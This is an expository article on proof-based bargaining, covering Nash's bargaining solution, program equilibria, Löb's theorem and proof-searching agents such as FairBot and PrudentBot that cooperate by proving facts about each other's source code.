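# Proof-Based Bargaining: How Programs That Verify Each Other's Proofs Divide the Gains from Cooperation

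## The bargaining problem and the logic of provability

Proof-based bargaining is the study of how computer programs can divide the gains from cooperation when each program can read the other's source code and prove theorems about what it will do. It draws on bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about parties who would all gain from an agreement but want different agreements, and on provability logic, the study of what a formal system of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. People usually need a court, a contract or a reputation to hold each other to a deal, but in theory a program can rely instead on a proof of how its counterpart will act. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that game theorists developed their standard concepts without mutual transparency in mind, so those concepts may fit AI agents poorly if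 other agents can read their code.

### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, that they are equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. Under those assumptions, he could represent each outcome as a point (u₁, u₂) in the plane, where u₁ is its value to player 1 and u₂ its value to player 2. The feasible set contains all the points the players can reach. The disagreement point, which belongs to this set, is what the players get if they reach no deal. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither player can gain without the other losing.

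In a simple bargaining game, two players can choose between two deals. The first pays 3 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, and the second pays 2 and 3. If the players fail to agree, both get 0. They may also agree on a lottery, such as a coin flip between the deals, which each player values at its average payoff. The feasible set is then the filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 3), the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the Pareto frontier is the straight edge from (3, 2) to (2, 3). Every point on that edge has the form (2 + p, 3 − p), where p is the probability of the first deal. Both players prefer every point on the edge to (0, 0), but player 1 likes (3, 2) best and player 2 likes (2, 3) best.

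An equal split, which here means a coin flip that gives each player 2.5, depends on the arbitrary scales used to measure the players' utilities. Nash took his notion of utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where a utility function represents only which of any two lotteries a person prefers. If u is such a function, so is au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. If we multiply player 2's numbers by 1.2, the deals become (3, 2.4) and (2, 3.6). Nobody's preferences have changed, but equal payoffs now require choosing the first deal with probability p = 8/11, about 73%, instead of 50%. If we instead add 1 to all of player 1's original numbers, no deal pays (1, 0) and the deals pay (4, 2) and (3, 3). The equal split is now player 2's favourite deal.

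Nash removed the freedom in b by setting both utilities to zero at the disagreement point, so that only gains over no deal count. The freedom in a remains. Unless someone supplies a way to compare one person's utility with another's, a rule for choosing agreements ought to pick the same one whatever a is. Beyond that, Nash imposed three axioms on a solution:

1. Efficiency: a point is not the solution if some other feasible point gives both players more.
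2. Independence: if the solution for a large set of possible bargains lies inside a smaller part of that set, it is also the solution when only the smaller part is available.
3. Symmetry: if swapping the players leaves the feasible set unchanged, both get the same.

Only one rule satisfies all of this. Among the feasible points where neither player does worse than with no deal, it selects the one that maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. Changing a player's scale multiplies every product by the same constant, so the maximum stays where it was. In the game above, the product along the frontier is (2 + p)(3 − p) = 6 + p − p², which equals 6 at either end and peaks at 6.25 when p = 1/2. The Nash solution is therefore the fair coin flip, (2.5, 2.5).

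To prove that no other rule satisfies the axioms, Nash takes any feasible set and rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Then no feasible point has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If one did, the players could use a lottery to reach any point on the line segment from it to (1, 1), and points on that segment close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the line u₁ = u₂ and has one side along u₁ + u₂ = 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the square's solution must be (1, 1). The rescaled set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is its solution too.

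The triangle is already symmetric, so the argument does not need the independence axiom. The symmetry also makes the two gains equal, but in other problems they can differ. In one of Nash's own examples, Bill and Jack barter nine small goods without money, and the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, measured on separate utility scales that have not been compared.

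Independence is open to doubt, and other solutions do without it. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) started from different axioms and derived a different unique solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could hope for. The two solutions differ if we forbid every agreement in the game above that favours player 2, so that the frontier runs only from (3, 2) to (2.5, 2.5). Nash's solution stays at (2.5, 2.5), but Kalai and Smorodinsky's moves to about (2.73, 2.27), because player 1 can still hope for 3 while player 2 can now hope for only 2.5. Neither answer seems unreasonable, so two sensible agents may disagree about what is fair. A 2013 rule addresses such disagreements.

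### Programs as players

Players can delegate the bargaining to programs. In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the source code of the others and outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs as usual. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces the idea to von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions, so no player gains by submitting a different program while the others stay fixed.

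The bargaining game fits this form if each program outputs either "refuse" or a value of p in hundredths. When both programs output the same p, the lottery runs and the players get (2 + p, 3 − p) on average. Otherwise, both get 0.

A program that receives another program's code could run it, but if player 1's program simulates player 2's, which simulates player 1's, the regress may never end. The program can instead try to prove things about the code without running it, as an engineer can prove that a sorting routine sorts every list without trying every list. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write this operation as a function with three inputs: a length k, another program, and a statement φ about that program. The function returns True if a fixed formal system contains a proof of φ at most k symbols long,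 and False otherwise. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then True guarantees that the other program behaves as φ describes. False is much less informative, because φ may be false, true but unprovable, or provable only in more than k symbols.

Much of the theory drops the limit k and lets a program act on whether any proof exists at all, which no real computer can determine in general. *Modal combat*, Arbital's online introduction to such programs, gives them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can answer this kind of question. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) also omits the limit, on the grounds that the logical tools have equally useful bounded versions.

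### Peano arithmetic and the box

The usual formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, including the principle of induction. PA can express claims about software because a coding scheme can assign every string of symbols a number, called its Gödel number. Programs, records of their execution, and proofs are all strings, so claims about them become claims about numbers. For example, "program X outputs 1/2 when it reads program Y" is then a statement of arithmetic, which PA may be able to prove.

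Proofs in PA are also coded as numbers. A mechanical procedure can check whether the number n codes a correct proof of the sentence with number m, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation. So "some number codes a proof of A" is an arithmetical sentence, which logicians write as □A and read as "A is provable in PA". The sentence □A belongs to the language of PA, and PA may or may not prove it. It differs from PA ⊢ A, which is the claim, made from outside PA, that PA proves A.

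The box obeys three rules, which Martin Löb put into their modern form in 1955:

1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

Rule 1 holds because any proof of A has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. Rule 2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. Rule 3 is rule 1 carried out inside PA, and it takes the most work to prove. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* omits the full argument, which it estimates would take about a dozen pages.

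### Gödel's second theorem and the ladder above PA

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as the denial of 0 = 0, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, that PA does not prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything.

This means that PA cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA, which is a problem for programs that reason about each other's searches. Everything follows from a contradiction, so if even one sentence has no proof, PA is consistent. PA can carry out this argument, so a PA proof of ¬□A, for any A, would give a proof of ¬□⊥. Suppose player 2 submits a program that refuses every offer, whatever code it reads. PA proves that the program refuses, and anyone who trusts PA can conclude that PA does not also prove that the program accepts. But PA cannot prove that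 no such proof exists, so a program that reasons in PA alone cannot establish that another program's search will fail.

The remedy is to add the missing statement, ¬□⊥, to PA as an axiom, which gives the theory PA+1. Barasz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof that this program cooperates, but PA cannot prove this. Gödel's theorem applies to PA+1 as well, so PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. PA+2 adds that statement as an axiom, and in general PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. Each theory proves everything the earlier ones prove and more. The added axioms are safe for anyone who accepts PA. If PA is sound, it is consistent, so the new axiom is true and PA+1 is also sound. The same reasoning applies to every later theory.

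### Löb's theorem

Gödel's work turned on a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove it? Either answer looks coherent, since the sentence is true if it has a proof and false if it has none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Löb settled the question three years later with a more general result:

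If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only for those A that PA itself proves. This is surprising, because the formula means only that A is true if PA proves it. Henkin's sentence H satisfies PA ⊢ □H → H by construction, so PA proves H.

Schwarz's textbook leads up to the proof with a mock argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, Santa Claus is real", and suppose that S is true. Then the conditional and its first half both hold, so Santa Claus is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus is real, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus is real. The argument fails in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot express "true" for its own sentences. It can express "provable", and replacing "true" with "provable" turns the argument into a valid proof, in which the assumption □A → A supplies the step from the provability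 of A to A.

The only other ingredient is Gödel's diagonal lemma: for any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Assume PA ⊢ □A → A, and use the lemma to get a sentence S with PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → A). Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. S → (□S → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 1 by rule 1.
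3. □S → □(□S → A), from line 2 by rule 2.
4. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 3 by rule 2.
5. □S → □□S, by rule 3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → A, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. S, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □S, from line 8 by rule 1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

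Patrick LaVictoire, in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), explains that Löb's theorem, a result in pure logic, keeps turning up in work on decision-making programs because it illustrates the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world, as a bargaining program does. Suppose player 1's program outputs p = 1/2 if PA proves that both programs will output 1/2, and player 2's program does the same. Let A be the sentence "both programs output 1/2". PA can prove □A → A from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, so both proof searches succeed and the programs settle on the coin flip without either having to commit first. FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, relies on the same step.

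### Enforcing a deal and choosing one

That argument doesn't favour the coin flip. If both programs use p = 1 instead of p = 1/2, Löb's theorem guarantees the payoffs (3, 2) in the same way. Tennenholtz proved a more general result about program games, using a method that requires no mathematical logic. Program equilibria can produce exactly those feasible payoffs that give each player at least its threat point, the level to which the others can hold it down. In the bargaining game, either player can hold the other to 0 by refusing, so each of the 101 lotteries, from p = 0 to p = 1 in steps of a hundredth, is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

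Explaining how programs can enforce a deal therefore need not settle which deal they will enforce. For example, if player 1 submits a program that holds out for (3, 2) and player 2 submits one that holds out for (2, 3), both players get 0, even if each program can prove exactly what the other will do. Nash's theory selects a point on the frontier but assumes that the players will keep to it.

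## Agreements enforced by identical source code, 1984–2011

In the oldest way for programs to enforce a deal, each program compares the other's source code with its own, keeps to the deal if the two are identical, and breaks it otherwise. This requires no search for proofs. The method's inventors applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In a typical version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who choose their actions directly end up with 1 each.

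The economist Preston McAfee described the device in 1984, J. V. Howard found it independently in 1988, and Tennenholtz reproduced it in 2004. As LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, McAfee gave a formula in the mathematical theory of computation, whereas Howard wrote a program in BASIC. Howard's program, presented in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, prints "Same Program" when its input is an identical program and "Different Program" otherwise. Replacing these messages with "cooperate" and "defect" gives the agent that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot.

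A program cannot contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on. With a technique called quining, a program can instead store a template of its code and rebuild the full text by inserting the template into itself. Tennenholtz's programs don't need quining, because each one receives both source codes as input and can check whether they match.

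Suppose both players submit "cooperate if the two programs are identical, otherwise defect". The texts match, so both players get 3. If player 2 submits anything else, player 1's program defects, and player 2 gets at most 1. The same holds for player 1, so neither player gains by switching, and the pair is a program equilibrium. In the bargaining game with deals worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), the corresponding program outputs p = 1/2 if the texts match and refuses otherwise. A player who submits something different gets 0 instead of 2.5.

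Because the condition concerns the other program's text and not its action, it avoids circularity: both texts are fixed before either program runs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions does.

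### How much the device can enforce

Tennenholtz's program for the general case works with any number of players. It contains a target strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies with which the others can hold that deviator to its threat point. The program goes through the players in order and compares their code with its own. At the first mismatch, it plays its part in punishing that player. If every program matches, it plays its target strategy. Every player submits the same text, but the program can identify the player it is acting for, so it can play a different strategy for each. A single deviator gets no more than its threat point. But if two players deviate together, the program punishes only the first one it finds.

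Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games. In a repeated game, players can punish a defection in a later round, while here the punishment happens within a single round. Tennenholtz's version covers only payoffs that the players can produce by randomising independently. Kalai and colleagues show what this leaves out with a game in which each player fights or relinquishes. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. A coin flip to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. But if the players randomise independently, each fighting with probability q, each averages q(10 − 8q), which is at most 3.125.

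To reach (5, 5), the players need a coin that neither can bias. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) builds one from the source code, using techniques similar to those of Kalai and colleagues. Each player draws a random string of bits and writes it into its program. The programs check that they match apart from these strings, then combine the strings, writing 0 wherever the bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. As long as one player's string is truly random, so is the combination, whatever the other player chose. In the fighting game one bit is enough: player 1 fights if it is 0, and player 2 fights if it is 1. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with lotteries like this, equilibria of a two-player game can produce every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least its threat point.

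Fortnow widens the range of enforceable deals further by letting a program run an opponent that fails to match, see its action and choose the reply that hurts it most. (To discourage endless simulation, his model reduces a player's payoff slightly for every step its program takes.) This harsher punishment can enforce deals that are worse for the player it threatens. Suppose each player picks a side of a coin, and player 2 wins 1 if the sides differ and 0 if they match. Player 1 can hold player 2 to an average of 1/2 by choosing at random, but to 0 by seeing player 2's choice first and matching it.

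This power is a drawback when the question is who gets how much. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni points out that even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's program might use a biased coin to hold the other player to an outcome barely better than mutual defection. With the payoffs above, the programs could have player 1 defect alone 66% of the time and both players cooperate the other 34%. Player 1 would average 3.66 and player 2 would average 1.02. This is an equilibrium because player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else.

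### Why exact matching is fragile

Matching programs also defect when they obviously should cooperate. An extra space in one program's text makes both players defect. Barasz and colleagues observe that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if their programmers had used different schemes for coding formulas as numbers. They compare a population of such agents to a war between incompatible cliques.

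A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that for any two programs to cooperate, their programmers would still have to anticipate each other. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's self-recognising program to one that also recognises similar programs, which he called its kin. This program can cooperate with more partners, but someone still has to specify in advance what counts as kin. Löbian cooperation, in which programs act on proofs about each other's behaviour, later removed much of this need for advance coordination.

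In bargaining, the need for identical code means that the players must agree on the division before they submit their programs. If one writes p = 0.50 and the other writes p = 0.51 in otherwise identical programs, both get 0. A general rule of division, built into a single program that everyone could use in any game, would at least spare them from negotiating each deal separately.

### A fair point on the frontier

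In 2009 Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote online as cousin_it, looked for such a rule. He split the problem into choosing a good and fair outcome and getting everyone to play their part in it. Code-matching seemed to solve the second, so he concentrated on the first.

His first proposal used only the Pareto frontier. For each player i, let rᵢ be the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs on the frontier. The fair point maximises the sum of uᵢ/rᵢ over all players, where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Dividing by rᵢ makes the choice independent of the scale on which each player measures utility, a property Nash's solution also has. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the frontier runs from (4, 0) through (3, 3) to (0, 4), so both ranges are 4. The sum is 1.5 at (3, 3) and 1 at either end, so the rule selects mutual cooperation.

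In the bargaining game the rule selects nothing, because both ranges are 1 and u₁ + u₂ equals 5 everywhere on the frontier. Slepnev knew about such ties and said they would need a more refined idea of fairness. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the discussion, found a related problem in frontiers that are almost straight. If we add a third deal worth (2.9, 2.11), the rule selects it because its sum is 5.01. If the third deal is worth (2.1, 2.91) instead, the rule selects that. Either deal extends the feasible set by only about a hundredth, yet the choice between them moves the outcome most of the way from player 1's favourite deal to player 2's.

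The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the objection that ended the proposal. A player may have an option that is too inefficient to change the frontier but still gives that player more than its supposedly fair share. For example, suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third action that gives it 3.2 and player 2 nothing, whatever player 2 does. The point (3.2, 0) lies well below the frontier, since a lottery between (3, 3) and (4, 0) can give player 1 an average of 3.2 and player 2 an average of 2.4. Because the frontier is unchanged, the rule still selects (3, 3), but player 1 does better by ignoring the rule and taking the third action.

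Slepnev first answered that no algorithm could punish a player with such an option. Wei Dai replied that the fair outcome would have to give that player more than it could get alone. Slepnev agreed and withdrew the idea, concluding that no rule based only on the frontier can give players a reason to adopt it. Nash's solution avoids this defect because it measures gains from the disagreement point. If that point is (3.2, 0), Nash's product is largest at (3.6, 1.2), which both players prefer to no deal.

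### Freaky Fairness

Slepnev's second proposal, in July 2009, started from what the players can secure without an agreement. He called the algorithm Freaky Fairness. It assumes that payoffs are in money, which the players can transfer to each other after the game, and it applies to any number of players. A program that follows it does this:

1. Compute the security value of every possible coalition, meaning the largest total that its members can guarantee themselves whatever everyone else does.
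2. Sort the other players into those whose source code is an exact copy of its own and those whose code is not.
3. If all are copies, play its part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, then transfer money so that each player ends up with its Shapley value.
4. If any are not copies, join the remaining copies in holding the non-copies, taken together, to their security value.

Step 1 allows coalitions to randomise. Otherwise, what a coalition can guarantee itself could depend on whether it moves before or after its opponents. In one of Slepnev's examples, the order of moves determined which player owed the other money.

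The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together. If players join a coalition one at a time, each can be credited with the amount its arrival adds to the coalition's security value. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. An online introduction, *Shapley values*, explains that this method has several intuitively desirable properties, although there is no mathematically correct way to assign credit for joint work.

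Two players can join in only two orders, so the Shapley value gives each player its own security value plus half of what they gain by cooperating. In the bargaining game, each player can secure 0 alone and together they can get 5, so each should receive 2.5. If payoffs are transferable, the programs can choose the deal worth (3, 2) and have player 1 transfer 0.5 to player 2. Wei Dai's objection no longer applies, because a player that can do well alone has a higher security value and gets a larger share.

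Slepnev argued that neither a single player nor a group could gain by submitting different programs. By step 4, a group that deviates gets at most its security value, and he thought the Shapley division would give it at least that much if it stayed. If so, the programs would form a strong equilibrium, a concept due to the game theorist Robert Aumann. *Strong Price of Anarchy* defines it as an equilibrium in which no coalition can deviate and make all its members better off. This condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, and many Nash equilibria do not meet it.

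### The $300 nomination game

The second half of Slepnev's argument was wrong, as a reader called benelliott showed with a three-player game. Each player nominates someone, possibly itself. A player with at least two nominations wins $300, and if each player has exactly one, nobody wins.

Any two players can secure $300 by nominating one of themselves, so one player alone can secure only $0. All three together can get no more than $300. In any order of arrival, therefore, the second player adds $300 and the others add nothing. Each player is second in two of the six orders, so each player's Shapley value is $100.

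If all three players submit Freaky Fairness, they nominate one winner, who shares the money equally. A player who deviates alone gets nothing, because the two remaining copies can take the prize. But if two players deviate together, they can nominate one of themselves and split the prize, taking $150 each, and the third player's single nomination cannot stop them.

The Shapley value gives each pair $200, although the pair can secure $300. A different division would not help. The divisions that leave no coalition with less than its security value form what game theorists call the core. If the three shares are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the core requires

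x₁ + x₂ ≥ 300, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 300 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 300.

Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 900, so the shares would have to total at least $450. There is only $300 to divide, so the core of this game is empty.

When the core is empty, no set of programs can be a strong equilibrium. No matter how the programs divide the money, some coalition receives less than it could secure. Its members can switch together to programs that secure the larger amount and share it so that each gains. benelliott therefore thought that Freaky Fairness did as well as anything could in such games. Freaky Fairness is still an ordinary equilibrium, because the Shapley value always gives each individual player at least its security value.

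The Shapley value may lie outside the core even when the core is not empty. Suppose we change the game so that the winner needs player 1's nomination and one other. Player 1 can now secure $300 with either partner, while players 2 and 3 together can secure nothing. The Shapley values are $200, $50 and $50, so players 1 and 2 together receive $250 but could get $300 by deviating. The only division in the core gives player 1 the whole $300. benelliott pointed out that replacing the Shapley value with a division in the core repairs the algorithm, though few people would call the result fair in this game.

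In January 2011 Slepnev added a correction to the original proposal, saying that the result applied far less widely than he had thought. The three pirates game, a later example, raises the same problem of coalitions for agents that use proofs.

The algorithm also gives no reason to accept the Shapley value. If we replace step 3 with a rule that gives player 1 $4.90 of the $5 in the bargaining game and player 2 the other 10 cents, two copies of the new program are still in equilibrium. Slepnev doubted that the method would extend to payoffs that players cannot transfer. He expected many efficient equilibria in that case, with no clear way to say which was better.

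### Proving one's code first

A program game assumes that all players submit their programs at the same time and that each program then sees the others' true code. In 2009 Wei Dai asked what would happen if AIs had to prove their code to each other. If one AI can prove its code unilaterally and the other cannot credibly deny having received the proof, the first should rewrite itself to insist on an unfair deal and then prove that it has done so. In the bargaining game, player 1 could prove that its program will output p = 1 whatever happens, leaving player 2 to choose between 2 and 0.

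The idea came up in a discussion of Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book about how people can gain by limiting their own options. In an example based on the book, two parachutists land far apart and need to meet. One announces a location over the radio and adds that the radio can no longer receive. The other can't argue and has to do all the walking.

Wei Dai concluded that Freaky Fairness requires both sides to consent to the exchange of proofs. In a unilateral exchange, a trusted device passes on a program's code and certifies that it is genuine. In a consensual exchange, both sides give the device a text, and it confirms the code only if the two texts are identical and match the running program. An agent that has rewritten itself to demand more then cannot prove the change to a player who does not consent. Slepnev replied that a player could still cheat by being "out of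 town" when the confirmation arrived, so that one side would believe the exchange had succeeded and the other would not. Wei Dai suggested having the programs exchange a long series of random bits over a channel that either player could cut but not read. To cheat, a player would have to guess the right moment to cut the channel, and the chance of doing so approaches zero as the series gets longer.

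Another participant challenged the assumption that the second agent would give in. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action that will cause the best result from its current position, so it gives in because 2 is better than 0. The participant saw this as a reason to reject the theory, since two such agents able to commit in advance would generally sabotage each other. The participant argued that if AIs were known to refuse unfair deals even when refusing left them worse off, committing to an unfair deal would gain nothing. Wei Dai answered that every agent would like others to believe it refuses unfair deals, whether or not it does, so nobody should believe such a claim without proof.

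## Cooperation by proof search, 2010–2014

In 2010 Slepnev posted two puzzles about programs that know their own source code, under the title *ai cooperation in practice*. In the first, a program checks every proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The puzzle is to work out what it returns. In the second, harder puzzle, two programs can read each other's code, and each looks for a proof that both return the same value. Each returns 1 if it finds such a proof, and 0 otherwise. If 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect", this is a way to play the Prisoner's Dilemma without comparing source code. The two programs may use different proof systems and different length limits, so Slepnev asked whether an AI built by humans would cooperate with one built by aliens.

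He had studied the logic for four days and expected his answer to be wrong or incomplete. Writing as Cousin it, he then set out the full proofs in *AI cooperation in practice*, with a length limit at each step. The program in the first puzzle returns 1. Its code guarantees that if a short enough proof of "this program returns 1" exists, the program returns 1, and a version of Löb's theorem with length limits then implies that it does return 1. Slepnev's full proof covers a program that searches in order for proofs that it returns 1, 2 and 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. This program also returns 1. Löb's theorem can't be applied to 2 in the same way, because the program looks for a proof about 2 only after its search for a proof about 1 has failed.

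For the harder puzzle, let E be the statement that both programs return the same value. If both find a proof of E, both return 1, which makes E true. So if E is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem E is provable. Both searches succeed and the programs cooperate. Slepnev handled the programs' different proof systems by counting a statement as provable only if both systems prove it.

He later rewrote the result as a draft paper. LaVictoire and colleagues date the draft to 2012 and credit it with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, held a workshop where Barasz and colleagues developed the idea into a general theory of such programs.

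### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. In symbols, where C stands for "cooperate",

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

*Is there only one FairBot?* notes that Slepnev's original condition is equivalent, although it looks different. If a program has a proof that both actions match, it cooperates, and so does its opponent. Conversely, if the opponent provably cooperates, then a proof that the program cooperates would also prove that the actions match, which would make the program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof that the program cooperates therefore exists.

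Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does too.

A version of FairBot with a limit on proof length has finitely many candidate proofs to check, and checking each one takes a finite number of mechanical steps. The search therefore always ends, and FairBot defects if it finds no valid proof. Two programs that instead ran each other and copied the result would never finish, because each run would start another.

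Now suppose that two programmers write FairBot independently, so that the texts differ. Let p be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and q the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the code, PA proves p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. It then proves each of these lines:

1. (□q → p) and (□p → q), which are halves of the two equivalences.
2. (□p and □q) → (p and q), from line 1.
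3. □(p and q) → (□p and □q), because a proof of both statements together yields a proof of each.
4. □(p and q) → (p and q), from lines 3 and 2.
5. p and q, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves q, the first program finds its proof and cooperates. Since PA proves p, so does the second.

The argument above works for mutual cooperation but not for mutual defection, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects when it fails to find one. Mutual defection looks just as consistent, since if neither program cooperates, neither should find a proof that the other does. But to derive it the same way, PA would have to prove that if both programs provably defect, then both defect. From a proof that the second program defects, PA would have to conclude that there is no proof that it cooperates. This follows only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

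The programs can be written in different languages and use different schemes for coding formulas as numbers. They can also search in different theories, since line 1 requires only that each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does. In an example from the 2014 paper, one FairBot searches in PA+1 and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the programs cooperate. But protection from exploitation also requires a sound theory. The FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, and that program in fact defects.

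### PrudentBot

Against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, FairBot easily finds a proof of cooperation and cooperates too. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also testing how its opponent treats DefectBot, which defects against everyone. It cooperates with X exactly when

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
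- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. FairBot and PrudentBot pass, but only because PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this test. Both defect against DefectBot unless PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that PA has no such proof, which PA itself cannot prove.

PA can verify that FairBot passes the test in PA+1, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. This is the condition in the proof above, so the two programs cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, since it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

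This table gives the result of every match among the four programs, with the row program's payoff first:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player can get 4 only by exploiting the other, and neither FairBot nor PrudentBot can be exploited, so nobody can get more than 3 against them. Any pairing of these two programs is therefore a program equilibrium. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot against PrudentBot is even a strong equilibrium, meaning that the players cannot both gain by switching together.

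Barasz and colleagues think it is a fault to cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Their deliberately silly example is a person with a cold, who can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus, in a sense, can stay mild or mutate and put its host in hospital. The payoffs could form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus staying mild. Many things can look like unconditional cooperators under a broad enough description. Negotiating with a virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

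### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger class. A modal agent X has a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[Z's opponent X cooperates] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

Every statement about Z's actions must appear inside a box in φ, so X can respond only to what is provable about Z. An agent that refers to no simpler agents has rank 0, and any other agent must have a higher rank than the agents it refers to, which prevents circular definitions. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it refers to DefectBot.

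PrudentBot needs this reference. Barasz and colleagues prove that any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent's formula φ has only one input, the statement that its opponent cooperates with it. This input is true against CooperateBot, and against FairBot it is "PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves the input is true, so φ gives the same result in both matches.

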